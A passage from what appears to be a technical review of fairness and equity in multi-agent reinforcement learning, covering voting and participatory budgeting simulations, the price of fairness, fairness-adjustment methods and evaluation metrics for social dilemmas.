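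The closest test changed only the reward, but it used a single planner and no voting. In *Smart Transportation Without Neurons*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) trained an agent to extend the metro networks of Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided each city's areas into five groups by house price and tried four rewards: the total travel demand a new line would serve, two versions of the generalised Gini function, and the demand served in the cheapest fifth of areas. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

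Maximising total demand favoured the more expensive areas, especially in Amsterdam, where they dominate the centre. The Gini rewards spread the benefits more evenly, and the version with the stronger preference for equality served less demand overall. Prioritising the cheapest areas also helped other groups in Xi'an, because different groups live closer together there. In Amsterdam, the resulting line mostly helped the cheapest areas.

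The size of the efficiency loss is hard to judge because the paper gives each line's numerical score only for the reward used to train it. Fairer objectives can also be harder to learn. In Amsterdam, a deep reinforcement learning method scored 35.7 on total demand, compared with 26.1 for a genetic algorithm, which searches by combining and altering candidate lines. On the stricter Gini reward, the deep learning method scored 0.76 and the genetic algorithm 1.35.

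## Do voters who learn to serve themselves produce unfair results?

The greedy voters in Kendall Square came close to the trained agents on equity without learning. A self-interested learner also cares only about its own gain, but it votes repeatedly, learns which votes win, and may settle for a second choice. Such learners can reach compromises that greedy voters miss. Whether those compromises are fair depends on how the votes are counted and what the agents are rewarded for.

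### Settling for a second choice

Suppose nine voters choose between X, Y and Z, and the option with the most votes wins. A voter gets 1 if its first choice wins, 0.5 for its second and 0 for its last.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Greedy voters elect X with four votes, against three for Y and two for Z. The total reward is 4, and five voters get nothing. Each voter's reward counts only its own gain, and a learner in the group that prefers Z finds that voting for Z never earns it anything. If both voters in that group switch to Y, Y wins by five votes to four, everyone gets at least 0.5, and the total rises to 6.

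Self-interested voting could also produce a worse result. If the three voters in the middle group switch to Z, Z wins by five to four, the total falls to 3.5 and the four X supporters get nothing. A win for Y and a win for Z are both stable, because no single voter can gain by changing its vote. But when voters start from greedy votes, only a Z supporter gains by switching first, so Y is more likely to win.

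Liekah's *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting* gives an example in which greedy voting leads to the worst outcome for everyone. Three voters decide on three proposals by majority vote. One wants only the first and second to pass, another only the first and third, and the last only the second and third. Each proposal has two supporters, so all three pass, even though every voter ranks that outcome last of the eight possible combinations.

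Liekah trained groups of 3 to 15 agents on ballots like this, with up to six proposals and 2,000 rounds of voting. The design follows *Learning agents for iterative voting* (2017), in which learners chose about as well as established voting procedures. After each round, an agent learned only its own reward, which depended on where the winning combination stood in its ranking. Liekah compared two versions:

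- **Linear reward.** With three proposals, an agent gets 7 for its first choice, 6 for its second, and so on down to 0.
- **Exponentially decaying reward.** An agent gets 1/2 for its first choice, 1/4 for its second, 1/8 for its third, and so on.

With three agents and three proposals, both rewards led to better group decisions. With six proposals, only the linear reward produced much improvement, probably because the decaying reward barely distinguishes between poor outcomes. The rewards for an agent's 20th and 40th choices out of 64 differ by less than a millionth of a point, so the agent gets almost no guidance until it happens to reach an outcome near the top of its list. Agents also had to experiment, because those that always repeated the vote that had earned the highest reward so far got stuck with a mediocre result.

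The voting rule was the same throughout, so these differences come from the reward and the learning method. But Liekah judged the results by the agents' average linear score, which favours the linear reward and does not measure how evenly satisfaction was spread.

### Two ways to count the same ballots

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Most cities count the votes with a rule called utilitarian greedy, which funds the most popular project, then the next most popular that the remaining budget can cover, and so on. "Greedy" refers to how the rule picks projects, not to voters' self-interest, and a city can use any rule to count self-interested voters' ballots.

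The main alternative, the method of equal shares, gives each of n voters an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that the voter supports. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, define a project's price α by

Σᵢ min(bᵢ, α uᵢ) = cost of the project

Here bᵢ is the money voter i has left and uᵢ is the voter's benefit from the project. In the version closest to current practice, uᵢ is the project's cost if the voter supports it and 0 otherwise. The rule repeatedly funds the project with the lowest α and charges its supporters.

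For example, ten voters have a budget of 100, or 10 each. Six support project A, which costs 60. Five of those six also support B, which costs 40. The other four support C, which also costs 40. Utilitarian greedy funds A and B, so four voters get nothing. Under equal shares, α is 1/6 for A, 1/5 for B and 1/4 for C. The rule funds A first, which uses up its six supporters' money. They can no longer pay for B, and the other four voters' money pays for C.

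Equal shares often leaves part of the budget unspent because the supporters of the remaining projects can't afford them. In the Polish elections that Faliszewski and colleagues studied, the rule spent only about half the budget when each district voted separately. Cities therefore add a second step to spend the rest.

Recounting real ballots under a different rule shows the effect of the rule alone, since the votes stay the same. In Warsaw, with all districts voting together, Faliszewski and colleagues found that equal shares would reduce the proportion of voters with no winning project from 16% to 6%. The average voter would have 43% more winning projects, although the money spent on those projects would fall by 13%. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023), equal shares also gave more equal results. A minority of poorly served voters gained, but most others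 lost, and average satisfaction fell.

Equal shares is less sensitive than utilitarian greedy to how people vote. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,800 participants in which results under utilitarian greedy depended heavily on the ballot format and on how many people took part, while results under equal shares were stable. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) similarly reports that when AI models vote on behalf of people who abstain, the models' mistakes change the winners less under equal shares.

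### Learning to vote in Aarau and Toulouse

*Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) combined learning voters with both counting rules. It modelled two real elections, with one agent for each person who voted.

| | Aarau, Switzerland (2023) | Toulouse, France (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1,703 | 1,494 |
| Projects | 33 | 30 |
| Tokens per voter | 10 | 7 |
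| Budget | 50,000 francs | 1,000,000 euros |
| Counting rule used by the city | Equal shares | Utilitarian greedy |

Voters divide their tokens among projects as they like. Each project serves one or more of nine impact areas, such as culture or public transport, and each agent favours some of these areas. Its reward is

R = Σ_w log C(w) × m/p × m/q × a(w)/T

The sum covers the winning projects. C(w) is the cost of project w, p is the number of areas the agent favours, q is the number the project serves, and m is the number in both groups. a(w) is how many of its T tokens the agent has put on the project. The formula does not include other agents' gains.

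Suppose an agent favours three areas and puts five of its ten tokens on a 5,000-franc project that serves two areas, one of which it favours. If the project wins, the agent gets ln(5,000) × 1/3 × 1/2 × 5/10 ≈ 0.71. If the project loses or serves no area the agent favours, the agent gets nothing.

A voter can distribute ten tokens among 33 projects in about 1.47 billion ways, too many for a standard network that estimates the value of every possible ballot. Adams and colleagues used a branching network, in which shared layers lead to ten branches, one per token. Each branch estimates the value of placing its token on each of the 33 projects and picks the project with the highest estimate, so the network needs only 10 × 33 = 330 estimates. However, every branch learns from the reward for the whole ballot, which creates a small credit assignment problem within each voter.

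Adams and colleagues trained the agents over 400 simulated elections and repeated the experiment ten times. They measured a voter's satisfaction as the proportion of winning projects that appear on that voter's ballot. In the table, "Real" refers to the residents' actual ballots, counted by each rule.

| Election and counting rule | Gini, real | Gini, learners | Average satisfaction, real | Average satisfaction, learners | Lowest satisfaction, learners |
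|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau, equal shares | 0.33 | 0.11 | 16.9% | 31.1% | 5.3% |
| Aarau, utilitarian greedy | 0.33 | 0.17 | 27.8% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Toulouse, equal shares | 0.33 | 0.09 | 9.9% | 23.6% | 8.7% |
| Toulouse, utilitarian greedy | 0.34 | 0.12 | 14.6% | 25.0% | 5.3% |

With the real ballots, at least one voter in each case had no winning project. The learners had higher average satisfaction and lower inequality than the real ballots produced under both rules. Their results were more equal under equal shares than under utilitarian greedy, especially when projects were weighted by cost in measuring satisfaction. On that measure, the learners' Gini index in Aarau was 0.30 under utilitarian greedy and 0.14 under equal shares, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for the real ballots.

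### What the satisfaction score measures

The satisfaction score compares the winning projects with the ballot an agent ends up casting, not with what the agent wants, so these results are weaker evidence that self-interest can produce fairness than they appear. Suppose a voter wants a skate park, which loses. If the voter instead names a library and a playground that were going to win anyway, its satisfaction score rises even though the city funds the same projects.

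The score also rises when voters spread their tokens over more projects. If an agent placed each of its ten tokens at random, a given project in Aarau would appear on its ballot with probability 1 − (32/33)¹⁰ ≈ 26%. Random voters would therefore average about 26% satisfaction, compared with 16.9% for the real voters and 31.1% for the learners under equal shares. In Toulouse, random ballots would score about 21%, not far below the learners' 23.6% and 25.0%.

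The same applies to equality. The lowest satisfaction in Aarau under equal shares was 5.26%, or one in 19, which suggests that 19 projects won. Random ballots would then have a Gini index of about 0.15, much closer to the learners' 0.11 than to the real voters' 0.33. Adams and colleagues did find that trained agents achieved higher satisfaction than untrained ones, whose choices were essentially random. But most of the learners' advantage over real voters in Aarau under equal shares could come from spreading tokens widely, which requires no compromise.

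Dividing by the number of winners also makes equal shares look worse than it is. Pournaras reports that equal shares funded 17 projects in Aarau, while utilitarian greedy would have funded 7. Although average satisfaction was lower under equal shares, voters got about 2.9 of the projects they had chosen on average (16.9% of 17), compared with about 1.9 under utilitarian greedy (27.8% of 7).

A fairer test would judge the learners' winning projects by the residents' original ballots, or by fixed preferences. The reward does use fixed preferences, but Adams and colleagues had to infer them by assuming that residents favoured every impact area of every project they had voted for, which they acknowledge is crude. Someone who supported three projects with two areas each could seem to favour six of the nine areas, and most projects would then look attractive to that person. The model also doesn't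 account for location, so a playground across town counts as much as one next door.

### Why the compromise favoured cheap projects

The learners gave a smaller share of their tokens to the more expensive half of the projects than residents did, and at least as large a share to the cheaper half. Adams and colleagues conclude that voters can reach a fairer and more satisfying result by shifting support to cheaper projects.

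Part of this shift follows from the reward, which uses the logarithm of cost. A 20,000-franc project is therefore worth only 16% more to an agent than a 5,000-franc project serving the same areas, so the agent does better with the cheaper one unless the expensive one wins at least 86% as often. If the reward were proportional to cost, the expensive project would be worth four times as much, and agents would have more reason to take the risk. Residents who think one new school is worth many small events would not see the shift as a minor compromise.

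The cheaper choices also left part of Toulouse's million-euro budget unspent. Adams and colleagues calculate each voter's share of spending by dividing the cost of every winning project among its supporters. The average fell from 667 euros to 502 under equal shares and from 669 to 567 under utilitarian greedy. With 1,494 voters, about 25% of the budget went unused under equal shares and 15% under utilitarian greedy. In Aarau, the average fell from 29.1 francs to 24.5 under utilitarian greedy. The reported rise to 31.2 under equal shares must be an error or use a different definition, since the whole budget is 29.4 francs per voter.

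### Adding a reward for agreement

Adams and colleagues deliberately left out any collective reward. Including one would mean assuming that voters care about everyone's welfare, and rewarding communication would mean assuming that they like a ballot more when others recommend it. They consider both assumptions defensible, but with a purely self-interested reward, nobody can object that the compromise is against the voters' interests. This is a good reason for the design, but it holds only if the reward describes those interests correctly.

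In contrast, *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (Majumdar and Pournaras, 2023) trains 50 to 100 agents on data from three Polish districts to agree on a bundle of projects that fits the budget. Each agent starts with the bundle closest to its real ballot. In every round, it exchanges its highest-scoring bundle with a few randomly chosen agents and raises its own estimate for bundles that others rate highly.

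The agents did reach consensus, but their rewards made this easy. Besides the communication reward, each bundle has a fixed reward based on its cost and on the kinds of projects residents proposed and funded in earlier years. This fixed part is the same for every agent in a district, so agents with different starting points are trained toward the same preferences.

The measure of compromise is better than the satisfaction score in one respect, because it compares the resulting bundle of projects with the bundle each voter preferred at the start. Compromise is 0 when the two bundles are identical and 1 when they have no projects in common. Unfairness is the coefficient of variation of compromise across voters.

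| Method | Average compromise | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian greedy | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Phragmén's method, another proportional rule | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Equal shares | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Learned consensus | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Voters who learned to agree had to compromise slightly more than under equal shares, a proportional rule applied to the original ballots, and the compromise was spread no more evenly among them. In the Rembertów district, most consensus bundles also used less than half of the budget.

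### When voters gain from projects they did not vote for

In the model of Aarau and Toulouse, agents earn a reward from a winning project only if they gave it tokens. Real residents can use a new library whether or not they voted for it, so they may do better by free-riding, which means leaving a project that is sure to win off their ballots and using their influence on other projects.

*Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) analyses free-riding in committee elections. Under proportional approval voting, a ballot adds 1 point to a committee's score for the first winner the voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. If a voter approves both a certain winner and a borderline candidate, the borderline candidate gains only 1/2 from that ballot. Leaving the certain winner off the ballot raises this to 1.

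Voters who free-ride by not approving a candidate they expect to win risk that candidate losing. Sinay and Gonen show that knowing about n/k of the other ballots can be enough to make free-riding safe, where n is the number of voters and k the number of seats. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, that is about 100 ballots. Ordinary approval voting, which elects the candidates with the most approvals, removes the incentive to free-ride but can leave minorities without seats. In one of their examples, six of the ten voters decide who wins all five seats.

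The paper also proposes a family of rules between these two. With the parameter d set to 2, the 1,000-voter election is safe against anyone who knows up to 152 ballots, compared with 89 under proportional approval voting, but a group that agrees on a candidate must be twice as large to be sure of representation.

*Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty* (Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki, 2026) tested whether learning agents would misreport their preferences. The simulated elections had up to 40 voters and 20 candidates, and each agent's reward depended on the committee elected, whatever ballot it had cast. When agents knew one another's preferences and could benefit from misreporting their own, they learned to do so, often by withholding approval from their favourite candidate.

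When agents knew only their own preferences, they instead learned to approve their top few candidates. The resulting committees passed all five tests of proportional representation that Bürgermeister and colleagues applied. One test requires that if enough voters to deserve a seat all approve the same candidate, at least one of them also approves a winner. These tests are easier to pass when ballots are short, because fewer groups then agree on a candidate. If the researchers applied these tests to the ballots the agents cast, equal shares would also pass four of the five automatically.

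The reward was the same under every rule, so differences in how the agents voted were due to the rule. Agents approved more candidates under the method of equal shares and a step-by-step version of proportional approval voting than under a step-by-step version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which counts only whether a voter has at least one approved winner.

The committees often had lower total welfare than possible because agents approved too few candidates. Bürgermeister and colleagues therefore tested a minimum number of approvals, equal to 40% of the seats, rounded down. Across 576 experiments, the minimum raised welfare in about half the cases and lowered it in 3%. It had little effect under the Chamberlin–Courant rule.

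Aarau similarly required voters to give tokens to at least three projects, which Pournaras explains was meant to stop them from putting everything on one. Adams and colleagues dropped this requirement to simplify learning. For a given set of winners, an agent's reward in their model is highest when it puts all ten tokens on the winning project it values most, which is the behaviour Aarau wanted to prevent.

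## How much efficiency does equity cost, and how should the trade be measured?

More equal returns often come with a lower total. In theory, the loss is small for two similar agents but can become very large as the group grows. In experiments, it has ranged from zero to more than half the total, depending on the task, how the agents achieve equity, and the baseline used for comparison.

### The price of fairness

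Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011, for problems in which a planner divides scarce resources. It is the fraction of the highest possible total that a group gives up by choosing the fair outcome:

Price of fairness = 1 − (total return of the fair outcome) / (highest possible total)

In the running example, A = (9, 2, 1) has the highest total, 12. Choosing B = (4, 3, 3) instead loses 1 − 10/12 ≈ 17% of that total, and choosing C = (2, 2, 2) loses 50%.

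They derived upper limits on the price for maximin and for proportional fairness, which is another name for maximising Nash welfare.

| Rule | Limit for n agents | 2 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 1 − (2√n − 1)/n | 8.6% | 46.8% |
| Maximin | 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² | 11.1% | 66.9% |

In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) show that the earlier limit on the efficiency lost to proportional fairness is exact only when the number of agents is a perfect square. Their own limit on this loss is 6.7% for two agents and 46.7% for ten.

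A simple case reaches the ten-agent limit. Three agents each need a third of a resource to get their maximum return of 1, and the other seven each need all of it. The highest total return is 3, which comes from giving the whole resource to the first three. Proportional fairness gives every agent a tenth of the resource, so three agents get a return of 0.3 each and seven get 0.1 each, for a total of 1.6, 46.7% below the highest. Maximin gives every agent a return of 0.125, for a total of 1.25, 58% below the highest.

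These limits assume that the agents can reach any mixture of two possible outcomes, by dividing a resource or by choosing at random. Otherwise, the efficiency loss can be higher. In the earlier example, two agents could toss a coin for a prize of 10 or take 4 each. If they can't toss, both rules choose 4 each, and the efficiency loss is 1 − 8/10 = 20%. If they can, each agent expects 5 and no efficiency is lost.

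The limits in the table also assume that every agent has the same maximum return. Suppose one agent would earn 100 from the whole resource and another would earn 1. Proportional fairness splits the resource equally, for a total of 50.5 and a price of fairness of 49.5%. Maximin on the raw returns gives each agent 0.99, for a price of 98%. Cao and colleagues use a version of maximin that compares each return with that agent's own maximum, so it also splits the resource equally here. Even then, the worst-case price approaches 100% as the group grows, and it is highest when one agent can achieve far more than the others.

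Rescaling returns so that every agent's maximum is 1 avoids this problem when returns only express preferences. Rescaling is harder to defend when returns share a common unit, such as the years of healthy life that patients gain from a kidney transplant.

In some problems, the price of fairness has no useful upper limit. In the model of *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), the worst-case price can come arbitrarily close to 100%. *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (2025) studies an employer who must pay agents so that none envies another. Even with two agents, the employer's best revenue without this rule can be arbitrarily many times the best revenue with it. That paper defines the price as the ratio of the two revenues, so losing a fifth of the revenue gives a price of 1.25, while measuring the fraction lost would give 0.2. Published figures can't be compared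 directly unless they use the same definition.

The limits on efficiency loss apply to exact solutions, and learning agents may lose more because they fail to find the best fair policy. The limits also do not cover inequality penalties, which can cause levelling down, where better-off agents lose reward and no one gains.

### The cost of sharing out travel

Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost for simulated vehicles. Agents start at random positions among obstacles, and each must reach a different goal. The group is more efficient when its total distance is shorter. Fairness is the inverse of the coefficient of variation:

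F = μ / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances travelled, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 give F ≈ 2.45.

During training, the program assigns each agent a goal and rewards it for getting closer. Aloor and colleagues compared three ways of assigning goals:

- **Random.** Each agent gets a random goal at the start of the episode.
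- **Shortest total.** The program minimises the sum of the agents' distances to their goals.
- **Min-max.** The program minimises the longest of those distances.

Suppose one agent is 1 away from goal X and 4 from goal Y, and a second agent is 4 away from X and 6 from Y. The shortest-total rule sends the first agent to X and the second to Y, for distances of 1 and 6. The min-max rule swaps the goals, so each agent travels 4 and the total rises from 7 to 8.

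Another version combined min-max assignment with an equity term that rises with F. In the tests, agents chose their own goals without assignments, based mostly on what they could observe nearby. All agents had trained in groups of three. Each cell below gives the total distance followed by F, both medians over 100 test episodes.

| Training | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
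| Random | 4.42 / 1.84 | 6.67 / 1.50 | 9.42 / 1.38 | 13.79 / 1.32 |
| Shortest total | 4.08 / 1.86 | 5.47 / 1.36 | 7.40 / 1.16 | 10.04 / 1.05 |
| Min-max | 4.06 / 2.11 | 5.81 / 1.58 | 7.64 / 1.35 | 10.58 / 1.30 |
| Min-max and equity term | 4.04 / 2.09 | 5.60 / 1.71 | 8.12 / 1.40 | 11.68 / 1.30 |

Compared with shortest-total training, min-max with the equity term raised fairness by an average of 21% and distance by 7%. The increase in distance grew with the number of agents, from zero with three to 16% with ten.

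Most of the gain came from the assignment rule. Min-max training without the equity term was about 17% fairer than shortest-total training and increased distance by less than 4%. Adding the equity term improved both fairness and distance with five agents, but with ten it increased distance by 10% and did not improve fairness.

Aloor and colleagues found that agents with the equity term sometimes loitered in crowded spaces because evening out the distances earned them a fairness reward. This is levelling down, since nobody is better off. Suppose three agents have travelled 1, 2 and 3 units. If the first two circle until they have also travelled 3, F becomes very large. If all three instead travel one extra unit, F still rises from 2.45 to 3.67.

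The loss in efficiency also depended on the task. In a second experiment, agents trained to form a circle had to form other shapes in groups of five. For a line, min-max training raised F from 1.34 to 1.70 but more than doubled the distance, from 6.12 to 13.16. For a figure of eight, min-max with the equity term raised F from 1.12 to 1.22 and slightly shortened the distance.

A short total distance can also mean that agents failed to reach their goals. With three agents, Jiang and Lu's method had a total distance of 1.52, but only 10% of its agents reached a goal. With min-max and the equity term, 99.7% did.

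### Adjusting what agents have already learned

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* presents GIFF, which adds fairness without retraining. Each agent has already learned action values, which estimate its expected return from each action. A central program normally picks the allocation with the highest sum of these values. GIFF adjusts the values before the program chooses.

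The adjustment starts with the fairness gain, ΔF. This is how much a fairness function F would change if the agent's total so far rose by the value of the action and nobody else's total changed. F can be a welfare function or a negated measure of spread, such as minus the variance.

The fairness gain does not show whether another agent needs the resource more. GIFF therefore adds a correction that compares ΔF with ΔF_avg, the average gain if one of the other eligible agents took the same action. The adjusted value is

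Q′ = (1 − β) Q + β [ΔF + δ (ΔF − ΔF_avg)(Q − Q_min)]

Here Q is the action's original value and Q_min is the value of the agent's worst action. The weight β sets the balance between efficiency and fairness, and δ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose two agents have totals of 8 and 2, and the richer one holds a job worth 2 to either agent. Let F be the sum of the logarithms of the totals, and let β = 1, so that only fairness counts. Keeping the job raises F by ln 10 − ln 8 ≈ 0.22, while giving it up is worth 0, so without the correction the richer agent never gives it up. If the poorer agent had the job, F would rise by ln 4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With δ = 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × (0.22 − 0.69) × 2 = −0.47. Keeping the job is then worth 0.22 − 0.47 = −0.25, so the richer agent gives it up.

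The paper proves that, for several fairness functions, the sum of the agents' separate fairness gains never exceeds the real improvement, provided that the action values are accurate and no agent's total falls. But the sum can greatly underestimate the improvement. If two agents start at 0 and both gain 1, the variance does not change, yet each gain considered separately appears to raise it by 0.25. The paper also proves that a higher β never lowers the sum in a given round of allocation, though the real improvement can still fall.

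Three tests used different measures of fairness.

In the ridesharing simulation, the program matched passengers with 1,000 simulated vehicles in Manhattan, using records of real morning requests. The aim was to reduce the variance in service across passenger groups or in the number of trips across drivers. For drivers, GIFF gave a better trade-off than Simple Incentives, an earlier method designed for ridesharing. At high fairness weights, one version of Simple Incentives distributed trips less equally among drivers than making no adjustment did, while GIFF continued to reduce the variance.

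The homelessness prevention program assigned households to one of four kinds of help, using their predicted probabilities of becoming homeless again. The goal was to equalise these probabilities between demographic groups, in 38 separate experiments based on features such as race and family size. For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the Gini index by 60%.

The Gini index could also fall if outcomes became worse for everyone. If two groups have a 10% and a 20% probability of returning to homelessness, adding ten percentage points to both lowers the index from 0.17 to 0.10. The paper guards against this by comparing methods at the same limit on the overall rate of return. It calls the ratio of the new overall rate to the old one the price of fairness, so a price of 1.05 means a 5% increase in the rate.

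In a job allocation task, four agents shared one job over 100 steps, and each handover used up one step in which nobody earned anything. One agent could earn 100 by keeping the job throughout. If the agents swapped after every step of work, the total fell to 50. With long turns, each agent could earn 24, for a total of 96. Agents earn equal amounts under both schedules, but short turns reduce the total by 50% and long turns by only 4%. With suitable values of β and δ, GIFF came close to the long-turn solution. With the generalised Gini function, setting both β and δ too high led to short turns.

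### When equity costs nothing

The price of fairness is zero when the fair outcome also has the highest total return. This is likely when each extra unit of a resource benefits an agent less than the one before. If an agent's return is the square root of what it receives, giving 100 units to one agent produces a total return of 10, while giving 50 to each of two agents produces a total of about 14.1.

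Equity can also raise efficiency when agents depend on one another, as in Jiang and Lu's factory. In Grupen and colleagues' pursuit game, equity barely reduced efficiency as long as the pursuers were fast.

The price of fairness can't be negative, because no outcome can exceed the highest possible total. If agents with an equity term earn more in total than agents with a team reward, the team-reward agents have failed to find the best policy. This happened in Xu and colleagues' first Clean Up experiment, so it does not measure the price of fairness.

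Researchers should compare the fair agents' total with the best total that any method has reached, or with a calculated optimum if there is one. If the optimum is 100, the team-reward agents earn 60 and the fair agents earn 70, the fair agents are 17% above the team-reward agents but 30% below the optimum.

### Plotting the trade-off

The efficiency loss in any single result depends on the weight the designer chose for equity. The Fair-PPO hospital, for example, lost almost no efficiency at one setting and treated 35% fewer patients at another. Training agents at a range of weights and plotting efficiency against equity for each is more informative. The useful policies form the efficiency-equity frontier, meaning that no other tested policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

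In Aloor and colleagues' results for ten agents, shortest-total and min-max training are both on the frontier, because shortest-total has a shorter distance and min-max is fairer. Min-max training with the equity term is off the frontier, because it has a longer distance than min-max alone and the same F. Random training is also on the frontier because it has the highest F, although about a fifth of its agents never reached a goal. The plot therefore needs to include the success rate, or failures need to be counted as a loss of efficiency.

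Varying the weight on equity can miss part of the frontier between total reward and equity. Suppose three policies have total rewards of 12, 9.5 and 8, with equity scores of 0, 0.4 and 1. The middle policy beats the first only if the weight is above 6.25, and it beats the last only if the weight is below 2.5. No weight meets both conditions, so the middle policy is never selected, even though neither of the others is better on both measures. Maximising total reward subject to an equity score of at least 0.4 would select it.

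Two methods are easiest to compare when they have the same total or the same equity. If one method has a higher total and less equity than another, it may simply have a lower fairness weight. Comparing their equity at the same total, as the homelessness test does, controls for this.

### The returns behind the index

Studies should report each agent's return and the lowest return alongside an equity score, because outcomes such as (8, 4, 4, 4) and (6, 6, 6, 2) have the same total and the same standard deviation. Aloor and colleagues' table has a similar gap, since neither the fairness score F nor the total distance gives the longest journey, which min-max assignment tries to shorten.

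Researchers also need to say whether they calculate the index before or after averaging over episodes. For the coin toss, the Gini index is 0.5 in every episode but 0 for the expected returns.

### Baselines and repeated runs

Each comparison group answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Random actions | Equality that arises by chance |
| Greedy agents | The effect of learning |
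| Self-interested learners | The effect of any concern for others |
| Team reward | The change in total and spread when equity enters the reward |
| Same method without the equity term | The effect of the equity term alone |

The last comparison is an ablation, a test that removes one component and keeps everything else the same. The Kendall Square study did not include one. In Aloor and colleagues' experiment, the ablation changes the conclusion, since with ten agents the equity term added little beyond what min-max assignment had already achieved. A fair ablation also tunes both versions equally. Otherwise, the version with more settings may perform better because the researchers searched harder for good ones.

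The same method can learn very different policies from different random seeds, or starting points, so it needs to be trained from several. Running more test episodes with one trained group does not measure this variation. Aloor and colleagues report the spread across test episodes and team sizes, but not across separate training runs.

Detecting a small efficiency loss takes many training runs. Suppose the total varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10%. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 10% × √(2/5) ≈ 6.3%, so a measured efficiency loss of 5% could easily be due to chance. With 50 runs per method, the standard error falls to 2%.

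### Unfamiliar and selfish partners

Agents that train together can learn conventions that other agents do not share. Suppose two pairs of agents both learn to take turns cleaning a river, but the agent on the left starts in one pair and the agent on the right starts in the other. Each pair is fair and efficient by itself. If one agent from each pair forms a new pair, both may clean at once, or neither may clean.

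Researchers can test whether a fair result depends on familiar partners by training several groups separately, fixing their policies and exchanging members. The result depends on them if the mixed groups do much worse than the original groups on total return, spread of returns or lowest return.

Pairing a fair agent with selfish partners is a different test, because they may exploit an agent that avoids getting ahead of others. The important figures are how much the fair agent loses and how much its partner gains. If the partner gains a lot, the partner's owner has a reason to use a selfish agent in any system open to outsiders.

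Hughes and colleagues came closest to this test when they trained groups in which only some agents were inequity-averse. But the inequity-averse agents learned alongside their selfish partners and could adapt to them. Agents that meet a selfish partner only after training may do worse.

### Four measures for social dilemmas

Each of the four measures from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* has a blind spot.

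| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward per step | Who receives the reward |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini index of returns | Whether everyone is doing badly |
| Sustainability | Average time at which agents collect rewards | How much of the resource is left |
| Peace | Average number of agents still in play at each step | Which agents are out of action, and why |

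The sustainability score is the easiest metric to misread. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that picks apples at a steady rate scores about 500. A group that waits and then strips the orchard in the last 100 steps scores about 950, even though it leaves no apples.

A high peace score can also be misleading, since agents may avoid conflict when one of them already controls the resource. Conflict can protect the apples by putting overpickers out of action, so a low score is not always bad.

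The measures can conflict, so reporting only one can change which method looks best. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) compared learning methods for managing a shared water supply. When all the agents cooperated, a method called NeurComm had lower equality than the other methods with communication, but a higher total and greater sustainability.

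*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) adapts the measures to groups of language-model agents that share a resource. Its survival time is how long the resource stays above a minimum level, and its over-usage score is the percentage of actions that take more than the sustainable amount. Both measure damage to the resource more directly than the average time of rewards does. But a group that takes nothing would score perfectly on both, so researchers still need to report efficiency alongside them.

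### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram helps explain why a group succeeds or fails. It plots an agent's reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. Suppose that in a group of five, cooperating subtracts 2 from an agent's reward and adds 1 to every agent's reward, including its own. The last column adds the guilt penalty described earlier, with a weight of 1.

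| Other agents cooperating | Cooperate | Defect | Defect, with guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Without the guilt penalty, an agent always gets 1 more by defecting, even though each of the five agents gets 3 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. With the penalty, cooperating is better when at least three others cooperate, but defecting is still better when fewer than two do. The diagram therefore shows that the penalty can maintain cooperation but may not start it, which can't be seen from the average return after training.

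In a game like Harvest, researchers have to estimate these payoffs by experiment. Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate by preventing them from picking apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cooperation. They trained groups with different numbers of cooperators and plotted the average returns, which confirmed that both games are social dilemmas.

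The diagram reduces every policy to cooperation or defection, so it cannot represent an agent that cleans half the time. It also averages over the agents of each type, which hides inequality among them. If agents differ in ability, the result may depend on which ones cooperate as well as how many.

### Payoff imbalance

Some equity measures apply to the training reward instead of the results. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model write reward programs for two agents in Overcooked, a game about preparing and delivering soup. Both agents received the same reward for each delivery, but the programs added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for useful intermediate steps and can differ between agents.

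Their measure of payoff imbalance compares these extra rewards:

Δ = Σᵢ<ⱼ |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| / ((n − 1) Σᵢ |Sᵢ| + ε)

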